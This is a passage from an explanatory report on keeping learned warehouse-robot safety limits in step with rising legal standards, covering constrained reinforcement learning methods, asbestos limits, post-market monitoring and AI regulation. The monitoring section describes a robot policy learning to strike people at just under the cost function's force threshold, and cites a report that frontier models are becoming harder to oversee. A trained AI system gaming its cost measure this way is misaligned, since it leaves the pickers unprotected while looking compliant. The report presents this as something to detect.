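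A different sensor gives the opposite result. Suppose that 12.5 of the 25 contacts happen when pickers walk into parked robots at the charging bays, however the robots drive elsewhere. A sensor that sounds a warning there removes all of these contacts, so that

R = 20√(c + 12.5).

One extra contact now allows about 10/√(c + 12.5) more output, which equals 2 when c is 12.5. Using the price keeps the entire safety gain, while retraining to the limit of 25 would again turn that gain into output.

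| What the company does | Sensor halves all contacts | Sensor removes 12.5 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the policy alone | 12.5 contacts, output 100 | 12.5 contacts, output 100 |
| Retrains with a limit of 25 | 25 contacts, output 141 | 25 contacts, output 122 |
| Retrains with a price of 2 | 50 contacts, output 200 | 12.5 contacts, output 100 |

A fixed price therefore keeps up with some improvements and not others, depending on whether the safeguard changes how much output the robots can gain from one more contact, and on the shape of the curve. Robots already close to their top speed would gain little from driving faster, so a price of 2 could preserve much of the benefit of the sensor that halves contacts. With the curve used here, the engineers would have to raise the price to 4 to hold contacts at 12.5, and they could not have worked that out before they knew what the sensor did.

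Perhaps the penalty for contacts should rise with the risk. HSE took that approach in its withdrawn circular on major hazards, telling inspectors to expect spending of at least one or two times the value of the benefit where the risk was close to broadly acceptable, and at least ten times at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Suppose the penalty for one more contact rises in proportion to the number of contacts, from 2 at 25 contacts to 4 at 50. After retraining with the sensor that halves contacts, the robots would settle at about 31.5 contacts a year. That is far fewer than 50, but still more than before the sensor.

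Ramirez and colleagues have other objections to fixed penalties. A fixed penalty sets a trade-off, but the resulting level of harm depends on training, so engineers often need several attempts to reach the level they want. In one experiment, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. A method that adjusts the penalty during training reached the target with 15 of the 20 settings they tried.

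They do accept that a penalty may suit a quantity with no clear threshold, or one that people are willing to trade against performance. ALARP involves both a trade-off and a threshold, since it weighs risk against sacrifice beneath an upper limit of tolerable risk. A company could therefore train with a limit of 25 and a price of 2 together. With the sensor that halves contacts, the robots would then stop at 25 contacts, and with the charging-bay sensor they would stop at 12.5. This is safer than using either the limit or the price alone, but the first sensor still increases output instead of reducing contacts.

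### The case for a limit as an upper bound

A stated limit has an advantage over a price for a requirement that nobody may trade away. Ramirez and colleagues note that people can check a limit, report on it and contest it. An inspector can count the contacts and compare the total with 25. If an engineer raises d to 31, anyone can see the change. Lowering the price from 2 to 1.8 would have almost the same effect, adding about six contacts a year, but it could easily pass for routine tuning.

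A stable limit is also practical because engineers can test successive versions of a policy against the same figure and compare one year with the next. If they changed d every time a supplier brought out a new product, each change could require another round of training and testing, which would add expense and another chance of error. People who complain that a moving standard costs too much are right about that expense. A fixed limit can also reveal deterioration. If the aisles become busier and contacts rise to 50, the company can see at once that something is wrong.

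A limit has all of these advantages when it serves as an upper bound that the robots must not exceed, whatever the benefits. The problem in the sensor example comes from using the same figure as a target for retraining.

### Britain's asbestos control limit

British asbestos law combines a fixed upper limit with a duty to go lower. The control limit is 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air, averaged over four hours. Employers must prevent exposure as far as is reasonably practicable. Where they can't, they must reduce it to the lowest level reasonably practicable, even if the air is already below the limit. If the concentration rises above the limit, they must stop work in the affected area until they bring it down. The limit also helps define the higher-risk work that only licensed contractors may do.

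HSE (2025) reviewed the asbestos limit after a parliamentary committee recommended a review and the EU decided to lower its own limit. In May 2026, HSE announced that it would keep the limit at 0.1. It found no clear evidence that a lower legal limit would reduce exposure or improve health, partly because employers must already reduce exposure as low as reasonably practicable. Contractors, hygienists and other specialists at an HSE workshop in May 2025 confirmed that most asbestos work is already planned to keep exposure well below the limit. HSE does not regard exposure as acceptable just because it is below the limit.

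HSE also reasoned that a lower limit would bring most asbestos work under the licensing rules, including low-risk jobs that contractors can already control, at significant cost to businesses. It thought that training, competence, site discipline and enforcement do more to protect workers than changing the limit would. HSE's *Asbestos control limit review published*, the press release announcing the decision, adds that very low concentrations are hard to measure.

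The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2668* (2023) cut the asbestos exposure limit from 0.1 to 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre, averaged over eight hours. Member states had until 21 December 2025 to write this into national law. From 21 December 2029, they must apply a limit of either 0.002, counting only thicker fibres, or 0.01, counting the thinnest fibres too. The European Commission has until the end of 2028 to assess whether the limits could go lower.

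Because the averaging periods differ, the gap between the British and EU limits can be smaller than it looks. A worker who spends four hours at the British limit and the next four in clean air has an eight-hour average of 0.05, which is five times the EU limit rather than ten.

The Directive's reasons are that scientists cannot identify a safe level of exposure to asbestos, and that new scientific and technical developments allow better protection. Laboratories can already measure 0.01 with ordinary optical microscopes, and the Directive sets a later date for the 2029 limits to give them time to switch to electron microscopes or an equally accurate method.

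HSE describes the EU limit as a different kind of instrument, one that relies more on masks than on controlling fibres at source. That is hard to reconcile with the Directive, which requires employers to reduce exposure "to as low a level as is technically possible" below the limit. Its measures include suction at source, and it restricts mask-wearing to the strict minimum necessary. The British Occupational Hygiene Society (BOHS), a professional body, makes this criticism in *HSE Holds the Line. The EU Has Pulled Ahead*, and sums up the EU system as "Same architecture. Tighter number. Stricter duty." The EU has therefore lowered its limit and kept the duty to reduce exposure further.

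BOHS accepts much of HSE's case, including its argument about the cost of bringing jobs such as floor tile removal under the licensing rules. It attributes the EU's lower limit to a political change, since the toxicology of asbestos has been settled for years. But it thinks the EU now sets the benchmark for ALARP. If British inspectors come to agree, contractors here will have to do more even though the British control limit has not changed.

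HSE has meanwhile been tightening other parts of the system. It planned to update its Approved Code of Practice on asbestos in 2026 and give industry 12 months to comply. According to *HSE News & Prosecutions*, a page from the asbestos training association UKATA, changes to regulation 20 of the asbestos regulations came into force on 25 November 2026, with a transition period.

The British arrangement is a good defence of a fixed number, but it depends on a duty that still applies below the limit. A contractor who buys a better dust extractor may not work faster and make more dust just because the concentration would still be under 0.1. Training a policy only to a limit of 25 imposes no such duty, so the company has to add one. It could keep 25 as the level at which the robots must stop, and tell the engineers that no retrained policy may cause more than the 12.5 contacts that the sensor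 already makes possible. Policies like those of Yao and colleagues, which accept a new limit after training, might make the change quicker, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

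## Whether an adjustable limit solves the problem

An engineer could reply that the limit doesn't have to be fixed in training. The company can train a policy that takes the limit d as an input, alongside the robot's position and speed. When the standard rises, the company lowers d from 25 to 12, and the robots drive more carefully from the next shift without retraining. Girstl and colleagues credit a 2019 model, the Budgeted Markov Decision Process, with making it possible to change the limit after training.

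### Training one policy for many limits

A policy has to learn through training how behaviour at a limit of 12 differs from behaviour at 25, because it cannot infer this from the numbers alone. Training at every possible limit would be slow, so Yao and colleagues' constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO) trains at a few limits and estimates the rest.

They first train ordinary policies at limits of 20, 40 and 60 and record what each one does. From these records, CCPO learns to predict the future reward Q_r and future cost Q_c of any action under any limit in a chosen range. It then works out, for one limit after another, how a better policy would act, by multiplying the current probability of each action by a factor proportional to

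exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η).

Here λ is the penalty weight on cost, which the method recalculates for each limit, and η controls how strongly the new policy favours the better actions. A tight limit produces a high λ, so high-cost actions become rare. The last step trains a single policy to reproduce all these choices, with the limit as an input.

Yao and colleagues tested CCPO in five simulated tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" must run or circle within boundaries. They set 13 limits from 10 to 70 and compared CCPO with four simpler methods, two of which appear below. V-SAC-Lag adds the limit to the robot's other inputs. C-PPO-Lag trains a separate policy at each of the three limits and blends the two nearest to the limit requested. The excess is the average amount by which cost went over the limit, counting zero when it stayed within.

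| Task | CCPO: excess (reward) | V-SAC-Lag: excess (reward) | C-PPO-Lag: excess (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.59 (711) | 5.32 (774) | 3.11 (638) |
| Car-Circle | 1.60 (406) | 12.18 (332) | 9.09 (440) |
| Drone-Circle | 0.32 (631) | 13.24 (694) | 0.45 (393) |
| Drone-Run | 0.23 (459) | 8.66 (356) | 9.46 (399) |
| Ant-Run | 3.13 (661) | 8.47 (616) | 5.16 (636) |

CCPO had the smallest excess in four of the five tasks. In Ant-Run, another blending method, C-TRPO-Lag, had a smaller excess, 0.22, but earned about 5% less reward. In Drone-Circle, C-PPO-Lag kept to the limits almost as well as CCPO but earned 38% less reward. A company that used C-PPO-Lag to measure how much output it would lose by keeping to a limit would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

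*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) learns only from recorded runs, which suits a company that cannot let robots learn by trial and error among people. At each step, SaFormer takes in the cost limit, how much of it remains, and the last 20 steps. It proposes 128 levels of future reward and an action for each. A second network predicts the future cost of each action, and SaFormer discards any action predicted to exceed the remaining limit. It carries out the action with the highest proposed reward among those left, then subtracts the cost incurred from the remaining limit.

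The researchers used simulated running and hopping robots and counted motor torque as the cost, so "safety" meant sparing the motors. On a robot called HalfCheetah, they tried four limits with each of three datasets, and SaFormer met 11 of the 12. It exceeded the tightest limit on one dataset, with a cost of 4,203 against a limit of 3,928. Two rival methods, BCQ-L and CPQ, had to be trained separately for each limit. In a comparison that gave early and late costs equal weight, both exceeded the limit on all three datasets. Staying within the limit sometimes reduced SaFormer's reward, which was 30% lower than CPQ's on one dataset.

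SaFormer stayed within its limits mostly because the second network checked its actions. Zhang and colleagues also ran SaFormer without that network, at three limits on each of nine datasets covering three robots. It exceeded 22 of the 27 limits, compared with 5 when the second network was used. A supplier's claim that a policy "accepts a limit" is therefore little evidence that the policy will stay within it.

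### Adapting to new surroundings

A policy may also need to cope with a new aisle layout. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SCARED that adapts to new tasks and new limits without changing the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy can do this because its inputs include a record of its earlier episodes in the same surroundings, with the costs it incurred.

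In each training cycle, the program picks a task and a cost budget at random and runs 20 or 50 episodes in a row, deducting each cost from that episode's budget. It then adjusts the policy to earn more reward, with a penalty only for episodes that went over budget. A single multiplier, which rises or falls according to the worst episode, sets the size of the penalty.

In one test, the robot had to find a goal on a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles, knowing only its own position. Obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre during training and near the edges during testing. Other tests used simulated vehicles with the same limited information, and running robots with unfamiliar target speeds. In every environment, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as episodes accumulated. Nearly all episodes stayed within budget, and a larger budget brought more reward.

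None of the three baselines managed this throughout. Safe algorithm distillation, which imitates recorded learning histories, improved its reward but not its cost in the vehicle tasks. SafeMeta and a penalized version of MAML update their parameters for each new task, but neither responded when the budget changed.

SCARED would be awkward to use in a warehouse because the robot learns where obstacles are by running into them. After a layout change, its first few collisions might be with pickers, who also move, unlike the obstacles in the grid. The company could first let the robots adapt in a closed aisle with dummies. Moeini and colleagues warn that choosing the budget may take expert knowledge, that hazards missing from the model remain, and that people should still oversee the system.

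### Changing what counts as harm

CCPO, SaFormer and SCARED all keep the cost function they had in training. If doctors find that light knocks cause injury, lowering the limit on hard knocks is a poor remedy. SafeDSR, Girstl and colleagues' quicker retraining method, addresses this by separating where the robot will go from how harmful it is to go there.

SafeDSR describes each combination of state and action with a list of numbers called features. It learns M(s, a), the features the robot can expect to encounter in future if it takes action a in state s. It also learns two sets of weights, w_r for reward and w_c for cost. Expected future reward is Q = M·w_r and expected future cost is K = M·w_c, and the robot usually takes the action with the highest Q − λK. If the definition of harm changes, engineers label examples with the new costs and relearn w_c. They don't need to relearn M unless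 the robot's behaviour has to change a lot.

Girstl and colleagues compared SafeDSR with 12 other methods in a simulated building, with a cost budget of 5, and counted the trips that reached the goal within budget during training. With one room, SafeDSR made about 3,800 such trips and the best alternative about 8,200. With two rooms, SafeDSR made about 2,100 and the next best fewer than 100. With three rooms, it made about 680 and the others almost none, although its average cost at the end was 5.8, slightly over budget. They had tuned SafeDSR but left most of the other methods on default settings, so the comparison may overstate its relative performance.

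Girstl and colleagues then moved the forbidden areas. SafeDSR found a route around a new square area by relearning only the weights. It also adapted when they swapped the forbidden and permitted areas, though further training sometimes worsened the results unless the feature network had first been given random observations from the whole building. A policy that has always avoided an area has little information about it. The researchers suggest that a real robot could learn from pictures of an empty warehouse.

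SafeDSR is at best a partial solution. It can penalize a new harm only if its features capture that harm. For example, a robot that cannot measure the force of a collision will not learn to avoid hard collisions in particular. The method also performs poorly in complex surroundings, and the current version chooses from a short list of actions, such as up, down, left and right.

### Decisions that remain with the company

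The engineer's reply defeats the objection that the limit has to stay fixed, and SafeDSR weakens the objection to the cost function. An adjustable policy also helps with the legal weighing, because the company can run it in a simulator at limits of 25, 20, 15 and 10 contacts a year and see how much output it loses at each step. Those results are far better evidence of the sacrifice than an engineer's guess.

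An adjustable limit also has a disadvantage for the company. The expense of retraining and testing counts as part of the sacrifice, so if a policy needs less of either, the company will find it harder to argue that a tighter limit is grossly disproportionate. A court would probably also allow less time for the change. People who think a moving standard costs too much may find that cheaper adjustments mean the company has to make more of them.

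But with all of these methods, a person still has to find out that a supplier has started selling a better sensor, add the sensor to the robot, and weigh the price of a measure against the injuries it would prevent. The setting stays at 25 until someone who has done that work changes it.

Even then, the right setting may not be obvious. The emergency-stop sensor halves contacts, so robots whose adjustable policy stays at 25 already cause only 12.5 contacts a year, at an output of 100. An engineer who lowers the setting to 12.5, thinking this matches the new standard, gets 6.25 contacts and an output of 71. The policy was trained without the sensor, so its settings no longer match the actual number of contacts.

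SaFormer and SCARED could go wrong in the other direction, because both deduct costs from a budget as they go. If the new sensor prevents contacts, more of the budget is left, and the robots may drive faster in response. The sensor's benefit could then turn into higher output without any retraining.

Some limits are also impossible to meet. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, define V_C*(s) as the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s. A policy can stay within a budget δ only if V_C*(s) ≤ δ. In the charging-bay example, an engineer who enters a limit of 10 will get slower robots and still have at least the 12.5 contacts a year with parked robots. Only a physical change, such as the warning sensor, can reduce that number.

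### Limits tighter than the training data

As the legal standard rises, the company has to lower the limit, and it probably has the least data for low limits. SaFormer's results suggest that such a policy is least reliable at these limits. Zhang and colleagues chose each limit according to how many of the recorded runs had a lower cost. Across all nine datasets, SaFormer met 26 of 36 limits.

| Share of recorded runs below the limit | Datasets on which SaFormer met it |
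|---|---|
| 50% | 9 of 9 |
| 30% | 6 of 9 |
| 20% | 7 of 9 |
| 10% | 4 of 9 |

Even the tightest of these limits was within the range of costs in the recorded data. To test limits below that range, the researchers removed every run with a cost under 3,928 from the HalfCheetah dataset on which SaFormer had failed, then set five limits between 3,700 and 3,900. SaFormer exceeded all five, by 264 to 346.

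Zhang and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small, with 202 runs while others had more than 1,000. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because SaFormer also missed three of four limits on a larger dataset for another robot, Walker2d.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theoretical reason. They study policies that, like SaFormer, learn from recordings and take a target reward and cost as inputs. Their upper bound on the gap between the request and the result is proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the minimum probability that the recorded behaviour produces the requested combination. This factor is 12 if one run in ten matches the request and 102 if one in a hundred does. The recordings rarely combine high output with very few contacts, so the bound for that request is large, though the actual gap may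 be much smaller.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a safety guarantee for a policy of this type. The guarantee assumes that every training run stays within the limit after relabelling and that the policy's cost predictions stay accurate in use. A busier aisle could make those predictions inaccurate.

The evidence for the other methods is weaker. CCPO was trained at limits of 20, 40 and 60, so only the tests at 10 and 15, which were stricter than any limit in training, resembled a rising standard. The published averages combine those two tests with tests at 11 looser limits. An average excess of 1.6, as in Car-Circle, would be about 2% of a limit of 70 but 16% of a limit of 10. SCARED was trained with budgets of 1 to 15 on the grid and 10 to 50 in the vehicle tasks. It was tested with budgets of 1 to 10 and 10 to 50, so never below the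 trained range.

Tight limits can also greatly reduce reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied one limit of 20 to six tasks, and in two of them the reward of every method fell to nearly zero. If that happened in the warehouse, the company would have a strong argument against achieving the lower figure through changes in driving alone. It would still have to consider a sensor that achieves the figure with less sacrifice.

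More training can correct some of these failures. Zhang and colleagues had SaFormer attempt progressively lower limits, labelled each new run with the cost it actually incurred, and trained on the enlarged dataset. After 200 new runs, SaFormer met all five limits it had previously missed. However, those runs start with a policy known to exceed the limit, so they should be done in a simulator or a closed aisle.

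### What to ask for before training

Preparing for a tighter limit is cheapest before the first training run. A company whose present limit is 25 should ask for a policy that also accepts lower limits, trained at perhaps 25, 12 and 5. Training at 20, 40 and 60 would mostly prepare the robots for looser limits, which the law rarely allows. Training at several limits adds computing costs, but far less than starting again would.

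A policy that only minimizes contacts would also be useful. The method in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes such a policy among those it switches between when the limit changes after deployment. In the warehouse, this policy would give the engineers an estimate of the lowest contact rate the present robots can achieve. If the company later needs a lower rate, it will know to look for new equipment.

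The supplier should report the contacts requested, the contacts measured and the output separately for each limit, not just as an average over all limits, and should do the most test runs at the lowest limits. At one contact per hundred shifts, nearly every recorded shift has a cost of zero whether the robots drove well or badly. Zhang and colleagues note that their method needs runs with differing costs, and that without them it may only imitate the recordings. The engineers may therefore need a cost that varies more, such as one based on speed and distance from the nearest person.

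The company should keep the raw recordings as well as the totals. Zhang and colleagues could use data that others had collected without cost in mind, because the recordings included every motor command and they could calculate the torque afterwards. The equivalent data for the warehouse are the force of each contact and the robot's speed, position and distance from people throughout the shift. Engineers can then apply a new definition of harm to old shifts.

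An adjustable limit can be raised as quickly as it can be lowered, and someone might raise it during a busy period such as late December. Supervisors should be free to lower it at once, but raising it should require a written decision from the person responsible for the risk assessment. The purchase contract should also give the company the simulator, the training code and the right to use both, because adding a sensor that feeds the policy will require retraining even if the limit is adjustable.

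## Monitoring after deployment

Once the robots are working among people, the company has to track how much harm they cause, whether the cost function still measures that harm, and what is happening outside the warehouse. A regulator may publish a new standard, a supplier may release a better safeguard, or researchers may discover a hazard. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a report on automated driving, notes that a safety argument can become invalid as the system, its environment and society's idea of tolerable risk change.

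The company gets some evidence of harm without looking for it, because the robots log their own driving and first-aiders write down injuries. But it won't learn from anything in the warehouse that a better sensor has gone on sale. Somebody has to check for new sensors, and a company can easily forget to assign that job.

### Why serious injuries are a poor guide

Suppose the maker claims that its robots cause at most one serious injury per million hours of operation. If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). At one injury per million hours, this probability falls to 5% after about three million hours, so the maker needs about that many hours without a serious injury to support the claim at 95% confidence. If one injury occurs, it needs about 4.7 million hours.

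Honest makers can easily fail the test too. Robots that cause one serious injury per million hours have only a 5% chance of completing three million hours without one, and robots ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

The warehouse runs 2,500 eight-hour shifts a year, or 20,000 hours, so the company would need 150 years to reach three million. A decade without a serious injury would be weak evidence, because the warehouse would have a 37% chance of such a decade even if the robots were five times as dangerous as the maker claims.

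The maker can do better by combining records from all its customers. With 200 warehouses of this size, it collects four million hours a year. It should expect four serious injuries a year at the claimed rate and eight if the rate has doubled. Chance makes the actual number vary, so the maker has to decide how many injuries should set off an alarm.

| Injuries that set off the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at the claimed rate | Chance of noticing a doubled rate |
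|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 21% | 81% |
| 7 or more | 11% | 69% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 55% |
| 9 or more | 2% | 41% |

With the alarm at eight, the maker gets a false alarm about one year in twenty, but misses a doubled rate almost half the time. Researchers often accept a 5% risk of a false alarm by habit, which here favours the maker over the pickers. An alarm at six would probably be better, as long as it starts an investigation and not an automatic recall.

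Combined records can also hide one dangerous warehouse. The expected number of serious injuries at each warehouse is 0.02 a year. If one is ten times as dangerous as the rest, the expected total rises only from 4 to 4.18, which is too small a change to notice.

### Counting something more frequent

Harmful contacts are much more common than serious injuries. With the sensor that halves contacts, and no change in driving, the warehouse should expect 12.5 a year, or about six in six months. If it investigates whenever it counts 11 or more in six months, the chance of a false alarm is again about 5%, but it now has a 70% chance of noticing that contacts have returned to 25 a year, as they would if engineers retrained the robots to the old limit. One site can learn more by counting contacts for six months than the maker can by counting serious injuries over four million hours.

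Over five years of six-monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 43%. Managers should know this in advance, or they may start to ignore alarms after the first false one.

The company also has to record how many hours the robots worked near people. If it adds a night shift, contacts will rise even though the robots are no more dangerous per hour. If the company also counts contacts for each picker, it can see whether one person bears most of the risk.

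### Safety performance indicators

Engineers who work on self-driving vehicles have the same problem, since crashes are rare and nobody wants to wait for them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, therefore requires developers to use safety performance indicators. The purpose is to keep checking that a safety case is still valid and to act when an indicator shows a violation (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*).

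*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) distinguishes indicators from ordinary evidence. Developers mostly gather evidence before an assessment, to support a claim. An indicator has a threshold, and crossing it is a sign that the claim may be false.

Lagging indicators measure harm or something very close to it. Wagner and Carlan's examples are deaths, other crashes, traffic violations and near hits. Leading indicators, such as sensor malfunctions, can give an earlier warning. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post, gives the example of a single sensor channel that fails to detect pedestrians. Another sensor may still detect them, so these failures can become more frequent well before anybody gets hurt.

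The warehouse could attach an indicator to each important claim in its safety case. The thresholds here are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The robots cause no more than 12.5 harmful contacts a year | Harmful contacts in six months | 11 |
| The robots drive no faster near people than they did in testing | Emergency stops per 100 shifts | 50% above the level in testing |
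| The aisles are no busier than in training | People in the robots' aisles at the busiest hour | The highest number used in training |
| The logs capture every harmful contact | Injuries in the first-aid book with no matching log entry | 1 |
| No further control measure is reasonably practicable | Weeks since somebody last checked for new ones | 13 |

Emergency stops are especially useful to monitor in this example. If engineers retrain the robots to the old limit, the robots drive fast enough that they would cause 50 contacts a year without the sensor. The sensor prevents 25 of these, twice as many as before, so the number of stops would jump soon after retraining. Supervisors' manual overrides are similarly useful, because each one means that someone disagreed with what a robot was doing.

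A leading indicator helps only if it predicts harm. Wagner and Carlan recommend comparing predictions with what happens later. If reported near misses fall by half while injuries stay the same, the pickers may have stopped reporting near misses.

UL 4600 leaves the choice of thresholds to the company. Its publisher, UL, states in *Intent and key principles* that the standard does not define pass or fail criteria for safety. The company's thresholds can therefore go out of date, just as a cost limit can. If the company buys the sensor but leaves its alarm at 25 contacts a year, it is still applying the old limit.

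When an indicator crosses its threshold, somebody must have the authority to act. Wagner and Carlan recommend that the developer start remedial work, which might mean taking the whole fleet out of service while engineers find the cause. Monitoring doesn't justify deploying robots too early, and they warn developers against setting low safety goals at the start on the theory that later updates will fix the faults.

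### Checking the cost function

The usefulness of a count of contacts depends on how a contact is defined. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The warehouse company intends that nobody get hurt, but its engineers specified that contacts above a certain force should be rare.

Training can widen the gap between avoiding what the cost function counts as harm and keeping people safe. Suppose the cost function counts a contact as harmful only at 100 newtons or more. A policy that slows down just enough to hit people at 95 newtons incurs no cost. Engineers should therefore check the force of all recorded contacts, including those the cost function ignores. A cluster just below 100 newtons would suggest that the robots have learned to stay under the threshold without making people much safer.

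The company also needs information that does not depend on the robots' sensors. Suppose that over six months the logs show six harmful contacts and pickers report five, with three appearing in both. The logs therefore include 60% of the contacts that pickers reported. If the logs also include roughly 60% of all contacts, the true total was about ten, but the company would have believed from the logs alone that its robots were right on target.

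This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two lists are independent. They probably aren't, because a hard knock is more likely than a light one to appear in both, so the true total may be higher than ten. The estimate is also very rough with such small numbers, but it is still a good reason to find out what the logs missed.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, recommend listing the reasons a claim might fail, which they call "defeaters". They separate defeaters that contradict a claim from those that only make it doubtful. Thirty logged contacts in a year would contradict the claim of 12.5. A broken force sensor would make the claim doubtful even if the log showed no contacts, and a company that looks only at its totals would miss the fault.

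Developers of language models have a similar reason to avoid relying on one source. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening. So an organization that relies on a single method, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may not notice when it can no longer oversee the model.

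### Watching the outside world

A court will also ask what the company ought to have known, so several people need to keep looking for changes in good practice. HSE gives five reasons why good practice changes, and a different person can watch for each. An engineer can follow new technology, and the purchasing manager can ask every year for new prices on safeguards that the company once rejected as too expensive. The warehouse manager probably hears first about new ways of organizing the work. An occupational health adviser is better placed to notice new research on injuries. Union safety representatives may be the first to know that people will no longer put up with a risk they used to accept.

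One named person should collect what these people find, add it to the company's dated file, and raise anything important at or before the next scheduled review. The file should also record searches that found nothing. If a court later asks why the company missed a safeguard, a record of regular, sensible searches is much better evidence than a manager's memory of them.

This work never ends, and those who think a moving standard costs too much could object to that. But the deafness cases show that the law does not require even a conscientious employer to find everything. The operator of a warehouse with ten robots may need to spend only a few hours a month on the work, and can share it with a trade association or the robots' maker. A maker with thousands of robots in use should expect to do far more.

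### Makers and operators under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes the provider, usually the developer, mainly responsible for monitoring a high-risk system once it is on the market. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers (the organizations that use the system) or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider needs a written plan, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

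Article 26 requires a deployer to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The warehouse may have to show in 2040 what it knew in 2027, so it should keep its logs for much longer, as far as privacy law allows.

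Article 72 covers developments outside the provider's own systems only indirectly. The Act defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from the use of those systems, so a competitor's better sensor would not appear in the data. But the provider must also judge continuing compliance, which Article 8 ties to the generally acknowledged state of the art. A careful provider would conclude that it has to keep track of the state of the art too, but a less careful one could leave it out of the monitoring plan.

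The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", postponed much of this. The rules on which systems count as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the deployers' duties in Article 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then will stay outside the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

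Article 72 was not postponed, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats it as applicable since 2 August 2026. But providers can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so the duty will probably have little practical effect until those requirements apply.

The Digital Omnibus also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to give providers more freedom to design monitoring that suits their organization, which is a reasonable answer to complaints about cost. But customers may find it harder to compare one provider's monitoring with another's.

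For the warehouse robot, the most important change is that machinery has moved to a part of the Act where Article 72 does not apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, so a robot maker should look for its monitoring duties in that regulation.

### In-service monitoring of automated vehicles

Rules for self-driving vehicles describe the manufacturer's monitoring in more detail. A UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road.

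There are two sets of rules, under separate treaties. One is a global technical regulation, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law. The other, draft UN Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of vehicles. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation is not yet binding, but it will come into force in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

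Under the draft global regulation described in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, manufacturers need processes to monitor their vehicles in operation, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to update their understanding of the hazards. Each vehicle must store safety-related data in a standard format that others can retrieve. Manufacturers must also define the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. A similar written list for the warehouse could make it much easier to notice when the aisles no longer match the intended operating conditions.

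The draft requires manufacturers to show in a safety case that their vehicles are free from "unreasonable risk", and it does not set a numerical level of safety. This lets the standard rise over time, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on good monitoring.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations before it can operate. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act distinguishes the company responsible for how a vehicle drives itself from the licensed operator that oversees journeys without a responsible person on board. It requires the Secretary of State to arrange monitoring of how authorised vehicles perform. Manufacturers, operators and government will therefore all help monitor the same vehicles.

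The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. TRL's *Outcome Reporting*, a study by a British transport research organization, points out that a fair comparison needs equivalent data on human driving in similar places and situations. Such data is hard to collect, partly because most human drivers do not record every near miss.

A warehouse might likewise compare its robots with trucks that people drive. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to buy robots, but it cannot show that the risk is ALARP. Robots that cause half as many injuries as human drivers may still lack an affordable sensor that would prevent most of the remaining injuries.

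### Dividing the work in the warehouse

Neither the maker nor the warehouse company can monitor the robots properly alone, because the maker has the records from every site, while the warehouse has the people, the aisles and the first-aid book. British law doesn't let the warehouse company hand its duty to the maker, so their contract should set out who does what.

| What to monitor | The maker's part | The warehouse company's part |
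|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Combine hours and injuries from all sites, and report the rates to customers | Record hours, contacts, near misses and overrides, and send them to the maker |
| The cost function | Check whether injuries at any site escaped the definition of harm | Compare the logs with the first-aid book and pickers' reports |
| The outside world | Follow research, standards and new safeguards for this type of robot, and tell customers | Follow HSE's guidance and other suppliers, including the maker's competitors |

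The company should not leave the last of these jobs entirely to the maker. A maker has little reason to tell customers that a competitor sells a better sensor, or that a simple barrier would protect pickers more cheaply than next year's software.

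## Learning from incidents

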